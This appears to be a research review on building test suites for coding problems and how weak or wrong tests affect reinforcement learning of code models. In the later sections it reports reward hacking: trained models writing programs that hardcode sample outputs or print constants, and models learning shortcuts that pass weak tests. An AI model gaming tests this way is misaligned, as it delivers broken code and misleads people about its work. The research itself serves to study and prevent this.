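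In one of their examples, a program must find the largest and smallest numbers in each stretch of a long list. The method reduced 96 wrong programs to eight. One of the eight looks up the answer before adding the newest number, and it fails eight of the ten official tests. Another reserves memory for 100,000 numbers when the list can have a million, and it fails only one test. If the collection had many copies of the first mistake, which is easy to catch, a test suite that missed the memory error would lose few points.

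This selection greatly lowers the scores. On 100 problems, Claude 4 with one test-writing method caught nearly 100% of all the collected wrong programs, but only a little over 50% of those in TC-Bench. On the whole benchmark, the best combination of model and method tested caught 63%.

Luo and colleagues removed easy and repeated mistakes from TC-Bench, so the 63% figure does not estimate how many ordinary mistakes a suite would catch. The full collection is a better guide to that. TC-Bench may be more relevant to training, where a rare mistake can become common once it earns a reward.

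The results also confirm the value of a reference solution. With DeepSeek-V3, tests whose outputs the model wrote itself caught 17% of the wrong programs, while the best method that used a reference solution caught 59%. Luo and colleagues then increased the number of tests from one to five times the rank. Doubling the number helped most, and going beyond three times the rank helped little.

The rank depends on the official tests, so it cannot distinguish two bugs that fail the same ones, and it leaves out bugs that those tests miss. A simpler check for redundancy is to delete tests at random and see whether the suite gets worse. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) did this with contest tests.

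### When a model's tests judge a model's code

Redundancy could be a particular problem when the same model writes both the program and its tests. Ma and colleagues plotted incorrect programs so that those with similar errors were close together. Programs written by models formed tight clusters, while those written by people were spread widely. Test suites based mainly on model-generated data also missed far more bugs in people's programs than in models' programs.

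When errors cluster, a single test for a common model mistake will catch many wrong programs, and a suite without that test will miss them. A model that writes its own tests may be more likely to leave that test out, because whatever led it to the mistake could also affect the inputs and expected results it chooses.

Models' programs passed tests written by the same model much more easily than AtCoder's official tests. But a weak test suite lets more programs through no matter who wrote them, so this result alone does not establish that a model's programs and tests share blind spots. The clustering may also partly result from comparing many people with only a few models.

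*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives more direct evidence from newer models. Four models wrote test suites from specifications for whole software projects. The researchers ran each suite on a correct program written by people, and also on a wrong program that the same model had written for the same request, where one existed.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct human program | Suites that failed the model's own wrong program | Projects with such a wrong program |
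|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56% | 13% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% | 20 |

Fable 5's suites passed the correct program only slightly more than half the time, yet they rarely failed Fable 5's own wrong programs (13%), as one would expect if the tests and the program came from the same misreading of the specification. However, the 13% comes from only seven projects, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's suites caught most of its wrong programs, but they also rejected the correct program more than half the time.

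Such a misreading could go undetected even if a second agent wrote the tests without seeing the first agent's code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a copy of the same model may repeat the mistake because it has the same training. The paper leaves open whether a fresh conversation is enough or whether the tests should come from a different model.

One recent experiment suggests that the strength of the model writing the tests matters more than whether it also wrote the code. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied models repairing programs after an update to the programming language or database the programs relied on. It compared how many wrong repairs got past tests by the same model and tests by other models. A model's own tests let through no more wrong repairs than the others, and those from the strongest model, GPT-5.6-luna, let through the fewest.

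This comparison covers only 21 tasks and four model families, and the researchers planned it after seeing their results. The models also chose only the test inputs. The old program supplied the expected outputs, so a model's misunderstanding could not affect them. That may be why the experiment found no disadvantage. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, the harm from seeing faulty code seemed to come mainly from wrong expected outputs.

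Studies that examine models' programs rather than generated tests also give a mixed picture of how much the models' errors overlap. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 224 contest problems. Different models' programs failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Running five programs and taking the majority answer raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share of the possible gain was below 30%.

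People's errors overlap as well, sometimes more than those of models. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared thousands of programs by people and by 14 models on three classic contest problems. They measured how much less often two programs fail on the same input than one program fails alone. For programs that fail on an average of one input in 10,000, these are the results for one of the problems:

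| Pair of programs | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|
| Two by people | 168 times |
| Two by models | 3,345 times |
| One by a person and one by a model | 6,342 times |

On another problem, pairs of human-written programs did better than pairs of model-written ones. The results therefore don't support a general rule that human errors are more varied than model errors. Mixed pairs usually did best, because people's programs and models' programs tended to fail on different inputs. This fits SAGA's success in using human programs to guide a model's tests.

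### Ways to make tests more varied

Some direct evidence supports mixing models. Ma and colleagues combined random test inputs from two models and measured verifier accuracy, averaged over suites of up to 50 tests. On Codeforces problems, accuracy was 20% with inputs from DeepSeek-V3 alone, 17% with inputs from Qwen2.5-72B alone, and 26% with inputs from both. Mixing often helped, but not always.

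The benefit of combining test suites from different models probably depends on the models' relative strength. In TestSuiteBench, adding two weaker agents' suites to the best agent's suite helped only a little.

A suite's tests can also be varied and still miss the difficult bugs. Ma and colleagues measured variety as the number of different failure patterns that the tests produce, divided by the number of tests. When they replaced SAGA's detailed instructions with a simple request to reason step by step, this ratio rose from 94% to 96%, but verifier accuracy fell from 33% to 19%.

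Another possible approach is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. No published experiment seems to have isolated its effect on the variety of tests or on the bugs they catch. *Unify and Triumph* (2025) comes close, with one setup that requests tests in several programming languages at temperature 0 and another that requests them repeatedly in one language at temperature 1. But comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of temperature, because they also differ in language.

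In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026), higher temperatures produced slightly fewer duplicate mutants but more mutants that were equivalent to the original or did not compile. Higher temperatures might also produce more invalid tests, but the study did not examine this.

The effect of post-training, the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant, is also unknown. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), one measure of variety fell on all eight tasks that involved summarizing, following instructions, creative writing or questions of values, but none of these tasks was test writing.

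The closest evidence on code suggests the opposite. *BARE* (2025) compared synthetic data from models before and after post-training. The earlier versions produced more varied data in every area except predicting the outputs of tests, where the earlier model tended to repeat phrases from the examples in its prompt. Predicting an output is a different task from choosing what to test, so this does not establish whether post-training makes test suites more redundant.

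## Building contest tests for training: CodeContests+ and HardTestGen

Programming contests are a convenient source of training problems because each problem has a precise statement and the contest site has already judged many programs that people wrote for it. But public datasets of these problems usually lack the tests, because sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode keep them private. A researcher can submit a program to the site and get a verdict, but this is too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs verdicts on huge numbers of programs.

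Dataset makers have therefore had to produce their own tests. Most tests in CodeContests, a widely used set of 13,610 problems from 2022, are random alterations of the few public inputs. For TACO, from 2023, a language model wrote the inputs. Both methods often produce faulty tests. When Wang and colleagues checked 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, only 67.1% had inputs that the problem allowed. Many tests are also too small to expose slow programs. According to *HARDTESTGEN*, 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests use correct logic but exceed the time limit on the official tests.

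Two projects from 2025, CodeContests+ and HardTestGen, tried to build better substitutes.

### How CodeContests+ makes and checks a test

CodeContests+ keeps 11,690 of the CodeContests problems and replaces all of their tests. For each problem, language models write three programs: a generator, a validator and a checker.

A model reads the problem, lists its limits and the mistakes that contestants might make, and writes the generator, which produces inputs, along with about 20 commands for running it. Each command specifies a certain size or kind of input. For a problem about a garden divided into squares, the commands can fill every square with one flower or with 1,000, and can place the important squares in the corners, in a line or in a block. The reference solution computes the expected outputs. Running a command again with a different random seed gives a new input of the same kind,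 so suites can be of any size. The published versions average 25 to 98 tests per problem.

The validator rejects illegal inputs. Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to do tasks, some of which must come before others. An input that requires A before B, B before C, and C before A is illegal because no order is possible. The validator reports which rule an input breaks, and the model revises the generator until every input passes.

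The checker decides whether a program's answer is correct. The task problem can have a vast number of correct orders, so its checker confirms that the program's order follows the input's rules. About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces accept more than one answer. For the rest, the model usually picks a ready-made checker, such as one that allows small rounding differences.

Validators and checkers can have bugs too. Wang and colleagues run each one on the sample inputs and outputs in the problem statement, which it should accept. This catches some that are too strict, but not a validator that fails to check a rule.

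### Results on real submissions

To measure the tests' accuracy, Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem, a total of 1.72 million across 10,166 problems. For each problem, they calculated the true positive rate (the share of correct programs accepted) and the true negative rate (the share of wrong programs rejected).

For more than 4,000 problems, the original CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The main causes were illegal inputs and the lack of checkers. These problems are almost useless for training because nearly every attempt earns the same reward.

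Both rates were high on almost twice as many problems with the largest CodeContests+ suites as with CodeContests. The smallest suites already increased the number of such problems by over 80% compared with CodeContests, with only a quarter as many tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from better tests and checkers. Roughly quadrupling the number of tests added comparatively little, which fits the diminishing returns that Ma and colleagues describe.

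### Four kinds of input in HardTestGen

HardTestGen covers more problems, about 26,600, and puts more effort into varied inputs. One of its examples gives two numbers of up to 500 million and asks how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn the first into the second. If this is impossible, the program should print −1. HardTestGen has four ways to produce inputs, with GPT-4o writing the inputs or the code that generates them:

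- **Direct:** The model writes ten small inputs itself, such as 120 and 51,840.
- **Random:** The model writes a program that produces random legal inputs. HardTestGen skips this method for the example, because almost every random pair would give −1 and a program that always prints −1 could pass.
- **By answer:** For problems like this one, the model writes a separate generator for each kind of answer. One generator starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by 2 or 3, so that a solution exists. Another produces pairs with no solution.
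- **Hacking:** The model imagines flawed programs and writes generators for inputs that would break them. A tiny first number with a huge second one slows down programs that try every combination, and two equal numbers test a special case.

HardTestGen also relies less on any single reference solution. It runs up to eight human-written programs for each problem and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The outputs on which they agree become the expected results. This protects against one bad reference, although two programs can still share a mistake. The precaution seems worthwhile, because for 6.6% of the 32,500 problems the researchers tried, every supposedly correct program was wrong.

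*HARDTESTGEN* measures the tests by precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct. In training, this is the share of full rewards that go to correct programs. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The table gives precision first and recall second, averaged over four levels of difficulty:

| Who wrote the programs | TACO tests | CodeContests tests | HardTestGen tests |
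|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61%, 79% | 52%, 86% | 79%, 92% |
| GPT-4o | 88%, 75% | 85%, 89% | 93%, 96% |
| Contestants | 81%, 81% | 78%, 86% | 79%, 93% |

HardTestGen has the best recall in every row and the best precision on models' programs, but not on contestants' programs. The researchers attribute this to models more often writing programs that are correct but too slow, which HardTestGen's large inputs catch. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of the contestants'.

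Precision also depends on how many of the tested programs are correct. On the hardest problems, which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rarely solves, 44% of its programs that passed the HardTestGen tests were wrong, compared with 82% of those that passed the TACO tests.

For the same model, average precision was 42% with the direct inputs alone, 65% after adding the random and by-answer inputs, and 79% after also adding the hacking inputs. Recall fell by less than one percentage point in total, so tests can become much stricter without rejecting many more correct programs.

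The researchers also deleted tests at random to measure redundancy. On 500 AtCoder problems for which they had the official tests, removing 60% of the tests lowered the official suites' precision by 0.63% and HardTestGen's by 5.94%. HardTestGen's tests are therefore less redundant, but its precision also depends more on just a few tests. Some redundancy, as in the official suites, may be a useful safeguard against gaps.

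### Wrong programs that still pass

Codeforces lets contestants "hack" one another by finding an input that breaks a rival's accepted program. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, February 2026) automated this. The system looks for programs that the official tests reject but the CodeContests+ tests accept. A model reads one of these programs, runs small experiments on it to find the bug, and writes code to generate an input that triggers the bug. The reference solution must handle the same input correctly. DeepSeek V3.2, the best model in the study, broke 65% of the programs with step-by-step reasoning and 24% without it.

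CodeHacker first tries to make the validators and checkers fail, and it found several errors in the ones in CodeContests+. One validator required certain values to be between 1 and 60, although the problem allowed 0 to 29, so it rejected legal inputs containing 0, a boundary value that a good suite should test. Another accepted up to about two million pairs of friends, although the limit was 100,000, so a correct program could run out of time on an illegal input. People had to repair the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases.

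Shi and colleagues then compared several sets of tests on 2,000 problems, half of which had more than one possible answer. They first removed illegal inputs from every set, and they used their repaired checkers on the problems with several answers.

| Tests | Legal inputs before removal | One answer: correct accepted | One answer: wrong rejected | Several answers: correct accepted | Several answers: wrong rejected |
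|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 96.5% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| HardTestGen | 97.3% | 98.3% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 75.4% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 84.0% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 100% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

CodeContests+ missed about 15% of the wrong programs, and the tests added by CodeHacker caught roughly three quarters of those. The second figure may overstate how well the added tests would do on unfamiliar programs, because CodeHacker designed them to break particular wrong submissions, and the scores seem to come from the same pool of submissions.

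The table also shows that the original CodeContests tests accept 99% of correct programs on problems with one answer once the illegal inputs are removed. Illegal inputs can make a suite look stricter than it is, since they sometimes cause wrong programs to fail by accident. When Shi and colleagues removed them from CodeContests+, the share of wrong programs it rejected on problems with several answers fell from 82.2% to 82.1%.

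RobustTests, from August 2026, also starts with wrong programs but has a language model write them. As Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, explain, their method has four main steps:

1. A model writes many faulty programs for each problem. The researchers keep those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, and only one program for each pattern of passes and failures.
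2. A model sees batches of these programs and writes tests that should make at least one of them fail.
3. A validator removes illegal inputs, the reference solution recomputes the outputs, and tests that break none of the faulty programs are discarded.
4. The method groups the remaining tests by which programs they catch and selects some from each group, which reduces redundancy.

This method doesn't need contestants' wrong submissions, so it could work on problems that few people have attempted. But each faulty program it uses must fail an existing test, which leaves out bugs that the existing tests all miss. The new tests might still catch some of those bugs by chance.

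### Stricter tests can reject correct programs

Adding tests also increases the risk of rejecting correct programs, because a single illegal input, wrong expected output or unfair time limit can make one fail.

Even a low rate of illegal inputs can affect many test suites. In the comparison above, 0.34% of the CodeContests+ tests had illegal inputs. If these were spread evenly, a suite of 98 tests would have a 28% chance of containing at least one. They are probably concentrated in fewer problems, because one bad validator can let through many illegal inputs for the same problem. Some illegal inputs are also harmless.

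The problem may be larger for RobustTests. Its validators rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% were invalid.

*HARDTESTGEN* illustrates the trade-off with a Codeforces problem about roads between up to 100,000 cities. The example uses five programs: one correct, one that gives wrong answers and three that are too slow. The paper compares HardTestGen with SymPrompt, an older method that prompts a model to cover the different paths through a program.

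| Program | SymPrompt (at most 8 cities) | HardTestGen (close to 100,000 cities) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts | rejects |
| Wrong answers | rejects | rejects |
| Three slow programs | accepts all three | rejects all three |

HardTestGen's tests rejected the correct program because it also ran out of time. The researchers suggest using slightly smaller inputs or a computer more like the contest site's. The trade-off between precision and recall was much better across 163 programs for a range of problems. HardTestGen's precision was 96%, compared with 62% for SymPrompt, and its recall was 91%, compared with 95% for SymPrompt.

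When a new test rejects a program, it can be hard to tell whether the program or the test is faulty. CodeHacker's tests slightly lowered the share of officially correct programs that passed. Shi and colleagues count this as an improvement, arguing that the rejected programs had bugs that the official tests missed. Expert programmers found no invalid tests in a sample of 600, which supports their view, but a few invalid tests outside the sample could also cause such a small decline.

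Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, faced the same difficulty when they added 430,215 correctness tests to CodeContests problems. They point out that when a program labelled "correct" fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable. They kept a test only if people's solutions agreed on its output, and dropped problems that had too few correct solutions or let too many wrong programs pass. They call this "trading recall for cleaner labels". It left 2,723 of their 12,275 problems.

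### Whether better tests improve training

Each of the four test-building projects trained a model with its own tests and with an older set. The table gives the share of problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, that the models solved on the first try. The projects used different selections of the benchmark's problems, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Problems | With the older tests | With the new tests |
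|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Easy | 95.8% (CodeContests) | 96.5% (CodeContests+) |
| | Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| | Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 105 problems in C++ | 37.0% (TACO) | 39.4% (HardTestGen) |
| Qwen3-4B | 287 from AtCoder | 43.9% (CodeContests+) | 46.7% (with CodeHacker's tests) |
| Qwen3-32B | August 2024 to January 2025 | 65.4% (CodeContests+) | 67.8% (RobustTests) |

The new tests did better every time, usually by two or three percentage points. That is not much more than the variation between training runs. When Chambon and colleagues repeated the same training, the 95% range for a single run's score was about ±1.1 to ±1.4 points, depending on the model, so two runs with equally good tests could differ by 1.6 to 2 points by chance. This is only a rough guide, because Chambon and colleagues used different models and problems.

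The difference between training with HardTestGen's tests and with TACO's is clearer when the model gets ten tries per problem. The model solved 56.2% of the 105 problems before training, 57.1% after training with TACO's tests, and 64.8% after training with HardTestGen's, eight more problems than with TACO's. With one try, training with TACO's tests slightly lowered the model's score, from 38.5% to 37.0%.

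For the CodeContests+ comparison, Wang and colleagues chose problems on which the new tests had true positive and true negative rates of at least 90%. This selection favors the new tests, so the gain might be smaller on randomly chosen problems.

Comparisons by other teams are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the same problems with several kinds of tests, using about 40 tests per problem. The model scored 65.3% with their version of HardTestGen, 65.4% with CodeContests+, and 65.8% with tests that a model wrote directly and then checked against the reference solution. The two more elaborate methods had no advantage over the simple one. In the study by Chambon and colleagues, adding correctness tests lowered the LiveCodeBench scores of all three models by one to two points, though this could also be due to chance. These comparisons suggest that a test suite can look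 better on labelled programs without making much difference to the trained model. They do not show that test quality is unimportant, a question that experiments with deliberately weak tests address more directly.

RobustTests also changes the reward to allow for faulty tests. A program receives 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction of tests it passes, so a correct program that fails one bad test still gets a little credit. This reward raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.8% to 68.4%, and from 66.0% to 67.2% without the validator, when more of the tests were invalid. Li and colleagues found no reliable benefit from partial credit, so it may be useful mainly when many tests are faulty.

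### Dependence on a reference solution

All of these methods need a trusted reference solution to supply the expected outputs. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 programming problems have both a public statement and a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is of limited use for problems without one.

*HARDTESTGEN* explores a possible substitute in which a model writes a slow but simple program to serve as the reference. A program that tries every possibility is often easier to get right than a fast one. On one AtCoder problem about combining dishes into meals, tests made this way judged submissions with almost perfect accuracy. They included inputs with 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, which a slow submission can't handle in time. When a model had to write both the inputs and the outputs, its largest test had only five of each dish,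 and a slow program passed.

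## What weak tests do to training

Researchers who built better tests for contest problems usually measured gains of two or three points after training with them. Other experiments deliberately used weak or wrong tests, with results ranging from a sudden collapse to almost no effect. All of these outcomes depend on how the training method uses test results to update the model.

### From test results to an update

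Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The model writes several programs for the same problem, and the tests give each one a reward. The method then compares each program with the rest of its group:

```
advantage = (reward - group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes a program with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

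Suppose a model writes eight versions of the delivery function. Two are correct, two make delivery free only above 50, and four always charge 5. If the suite tests only 60 and 20, four programs pass. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing program gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. If the suite also has a correct test at 50, only two programs pass. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433, so each of those two gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73.

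| Programs | Tests at 60 and 20 only | Plus "50 gives 0" | Plus "50 gives 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two free only above 50 | +1 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Four that always charge 5 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Training with the weak tests reinforces the programs with the subtle bug as much as the correct ones. It still helps, because it makes the programs that always charge 5 less common. In the simplest case, the correct and the buggy programs would each rise from a quarter of the model's attempts to half. All eight attempts would then pass, every advantage would be zero, and training on this problem would stop with half of the programs wrong.

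A wrong expected output can do more harm. In the last column, training encourages the bug and discourages the correct programs. Often, though, none of the eight programs matches the wrong output, so they all fail, every advantage is again zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a wrong program that passes the tests on a hard problem is reinforced especially strongly. Some methods leave out the division, but programs with equal rewards still get equal advantages.

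### A collapse on contest problems

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on math and then on coding contest problems. They used all-or-nothing scoring and chose tests with special cases and extreme inputs. They left out problems with several right answers and ended up with 8,520 problems.

To see what less careful selection would do, they added worse problems in two experiments:

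- **Weak tests:** They mixed in unfiltered problems from other training sets, including the one behind an open model called DeepCoder. Some wrong programs pass all the tests in that set. Accuracy on the evaluation problems fell suddenly midway through training.
- **Wrong tests:** They mixed in problems with tests that they could not verify or that the official solution failed. Accuracy leveled off early and did not improve further.

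Chen and colleagues guess that the weak tests taught the model to write programs that ignore special cases or slowly try every possibility, and that these programs then failed the stricter evaluation. They also guess that the wrong tests may have taught it to avoid some correct algorithms, which it then failed to use on similar problems. Both ideas fit the arithmetic above, but the experiments measured only accuracy, which does not show how the model's programs changed.

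The results appear as a graph, and the text does not give the size of the fall, the share of weak problems or the number of runs. The experiments also added new problems instead of changing the tests for the same ones, so the unfiltered problems may have differed in difficulty, or had wrong tests as well as weak ones. DeepCoder's developers had trained on their set with good results. In the scores that Chen and colleagues list, DeepCoder solved 57.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 53.1% for the model it started from.

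A sudden fall can also have causes unrelated to tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model repeatedly on 160 software repair tasks without changing the tests. With one widely available training setup, the reward climbed to about 70% and then collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. They trace this partly to rewards for attempts in which the surrounding software had helped the model recover from a badly formed command. NVIDIA used a different setup, with measures to keep training stable, so this may not explain its result, but repeated runs would make it easier to rule out a chance failure.

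### Almost no effect on short exercises

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found wrong fixes that tests had accepted in the training data of coding agents, but did not measure their effect on training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of weak tests on training with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

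Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises, using either the original tests or the additional ones for the reward. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each kind of test, keeping everything else the same, and then scored the models on 292 other exercises with extensive tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and how large a difference would count as important (1.5 percentage points) before the main runs.

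The models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher on the new exercises (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The difference also stayed within the 1.5-point margin for two other small models. The weak tests inflated scores during training by 8.4 points, but this extra reward had no visible effect on the models' ability.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that had earned a reward but failed the additional tests, and judged about 48% of them to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty additional test, an illegal input or a time limit. Errors in the additional tests may have hidden some of the benefit of a stricter suite.

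The model showed little sign of learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of the reward going to programs that failed the additional tests stayed about the same throughout training, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang also trained two other models for 800 steps and found no growth in this share either, although the result for one was too uncertain to rule out a moderate rise.

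Zhang explains that advantages are calculated within each group, so if correct and wrong programs in the same group all pass, they get equal advantages and training does not favor the wrong ones. But in 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the additional tests. In those groups, training reinforced only programs that were wrong or at least suspect.

Training raised the models' scores on the new exercises by only about two points with either kind of test. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference between the two is more than a third of that gain, so although the measured difference is small, weak tests could still have substantially reduced how much the models learned.

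An average could also hide harm on particular kinds of exercise. In the main model, the stronger tests gave a 1.6-point advantage on new exercises whose original tests were weak, and almost none on the rest. Zhang found this only after looking at the data, and a second model showed the opposite pattern, so the result may well be due to chance.

### Wrong expected outputs and partial credit

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on contest problems that language models had invented. No trusted reference solution existed, so they ran several model-written solutions on each test input and took the most common output as the expected one.

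To estimate how often this vote is wrong, Wu and colleagues tried it on 500 real problems with known answers. With eight solutions per problem, 5.27% of the expected outputs were wrong. The error rate in the training set may be different. People also checked 150 of the invented problems, taken from the data for an earlier training stage, and found incorrect test outputs in 12.7% of them. Almost all of these had an empty expected output, and Wu and colleagues then added a filter to remove such cases.

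Reinforcement learning on 40,000 invented problems still improved the models. On a version of LiveCodeBench, the smaller model went from 60.3% to 62.9% and the larger from 64.2% to 67.5%. Models can evidently learn even when some expected outputs are wrong, but Wu and colleagues did not train on the same problems with corrected tests, so it is unknown how much more the models could have gained.

Wu and colleagues reward each program by the share of tests it passes, which may have limited the harm from wrong tests. If one test in a suite of 20 has a wrong expected output, a correct program still scores 95%, well above a program that fails half the tests. All the correct programs lose the same amount, so comparing programs within the group removes much of the effect.

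Under all-or-nothing scoring, that one bad test would give every correct program a zero. If 5.27% of expected outputs were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, about two thirds of 20-test suites would contain at least one wrong output, or fewer if the errors cluster in certain problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even with partial credit, a buggy program scores higher than a correct one if a common bug produces exactly the wrong output that the test expects.

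Wu and colleagues also looked for reward hacking in 700 programs that the trained model wrote for LiveCodeBench problems, and found suspicious patterns in 60 (8.6%). Of these, 56 contained the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement, and four just printed a constant or a similar guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the other one also contained a correct general solution.

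Hacking therefore did not inflate the benchmark score. But a program that handles only the samples could still earn partial credit in training if some tests there resemble the samples. The count covers only the model after reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much of this behavior the training caused.

Li and colleagues found that partial credit did not reliably help compared with all-or-nothing scoring. Their main model learned faster with partial credit at first, but the advantage disappeared. By the end, for 97% of the training problems, either both versions of the model could solve the problem or neither could.

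Li and colleagues traced the problem to groups in which every program fails at least one test. Partial credit still updates the model on these groups, but the update may not move it toward a correct program. To check, they took 392 coding problems with such groups, made one small update from each group's partial scores, and measured whether the model became more likely to write a known correct solution. On average, the likelihood hardly changed.

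The reason seems to be that the updates from different programs cancel out. In one problem, the model must compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and then divided. This produced enormous numbers and the program eventually ran out of time, but it passed 84% of the tests. Another attempt used a more promising method but had a mistake and passed fewer tests, so partial credit encouraged the first attempt and discouraged the second.

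To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those with an unsuitable approach. In 57.4% of the 392 problems, partial credit encouraged at least one program with an unsuitable approach and discouraged at least one that was close to correct. The sorting depends on a model's judgment, but the result agrees with the direct measurement of the updates.

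These findings are compatible with the success of *X-Coder*, because Li and colleagues used problems whose tests a known solution had passed, so they had less need to guard against wrong expected outputs. Partial credit doesn't solve the problem of weak tests, because a wrong program that passes all of them still gets the full reward.

### Stronger tests for the same repair tasks

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that stronger tests can help. Their tasks come from three public collections of software issues like those in SWE-bench Verified. Another agent checked 17,861 of these tasks by writing plausible but wrong fixes and running each task's tests on them. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong fix earned the full reward.

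They then strengthened the tests for most of these tasks. Each new check had to follow from the issue or from established behavior of the software, and the reference solution had to pass it. This gave them 4,889 tasks, each with two versions of the tests. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version and measured its success on SWE-bench Verified.

Before training, the model solved about 47% of the benchmark's issues. After 200 steps of training with the stronger tests, it solved 59.1%. With the original tests, its best score in 350 steps was 55.5%.

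The weak tests also made the model look more successful in training than it was. If all eight attempts at a task passed, Liu and colleagues counted the task as mastered and stopped using it. By step 250, the model had mastered 40.9% of the tasks according to the original tests but only 29.0% according to the stronger ones. If the eight passing fixes were wrong, the model could no longer learn from that task.

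Liu and colleagues interpret the difference in mastery as an estimate of false success. It may be an overestimate, because the stronger tests could also reject some correct fixes that differ from the reference solution. Most of their comparisons have only one run per condition. The difference of 3.6 points is larger than the roughly two points that chance could produce between runs in Chambon and colleagues' experiments, but those used other models and tasks.

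A second comparison covers a wider range of faults. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on 7,500 tasks in which the issue, the tests and the reference solution agreed, and separately on 7,500 tasks that had failed this check. Some of the rejected tasks had weak tests, and others had tests that were too strict or checked the wrong thing. The model trained on the consistent tasks did better at all five points of comparison. It also mastered more of its tasks (35.3% against 23.8%), probably because it used fewer attempts on tasks that it could not complete as graded. This resembles the early stall that NVIDIA saw with wrong tests.

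### Why the results differ

The experiments with weak tests differ in how many tasks were affected and how much the model had to learn. For Chen and colleagues, the table shows the gains of their main models during training on code.

| Study | Tasks known to have weak tests | Gain with the better tests | Cost of the weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 77 of 250 | about 2 points | 0.2 points |
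| Chen and colleagues | share not stated | 2.5 to 7.4 points | sudden fall, size not stated |
| Liu and colleagues | all 4,889 | about 12 points | at least 3.6 points |

Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong fix, while 31% of Zhang's exercises had tests with a known weakness. The loss was about a tenth of the total gain in Zhang's experiment and almost a third in Liu's, which is roughly what we would expect if the harm were proportional to the share of weak tasks. However, Zhang's interval includes zero, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

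The kind of task probably matters too. In a short exercise, a wrong program that passes the tests is usually a genuine attempt with a small mistake, and the mistakes differ between exercises. Rewarding one may have little effect on how the model does other exercises. Contest problems and repair tasks offer shortcuts that work more widely. If small test inputs let slow programs pass, a model can learn to solve many problems by trying every possibility, and those programs will then fail an evaluation with large inputs. This would explain why Chen and colleagues saw a large effect, but nobody has checked whether their model changed in this way.

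Model size and training length could add to the difference. Zhang used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short runs, and none of the three models changed much during training. A larger model that trains for longer generates more kinds of program, so it has more chances to generate one that the tests wrongly accept. The 800-step runs are slight evidence against this, but they used the same small models and 250 exercises.

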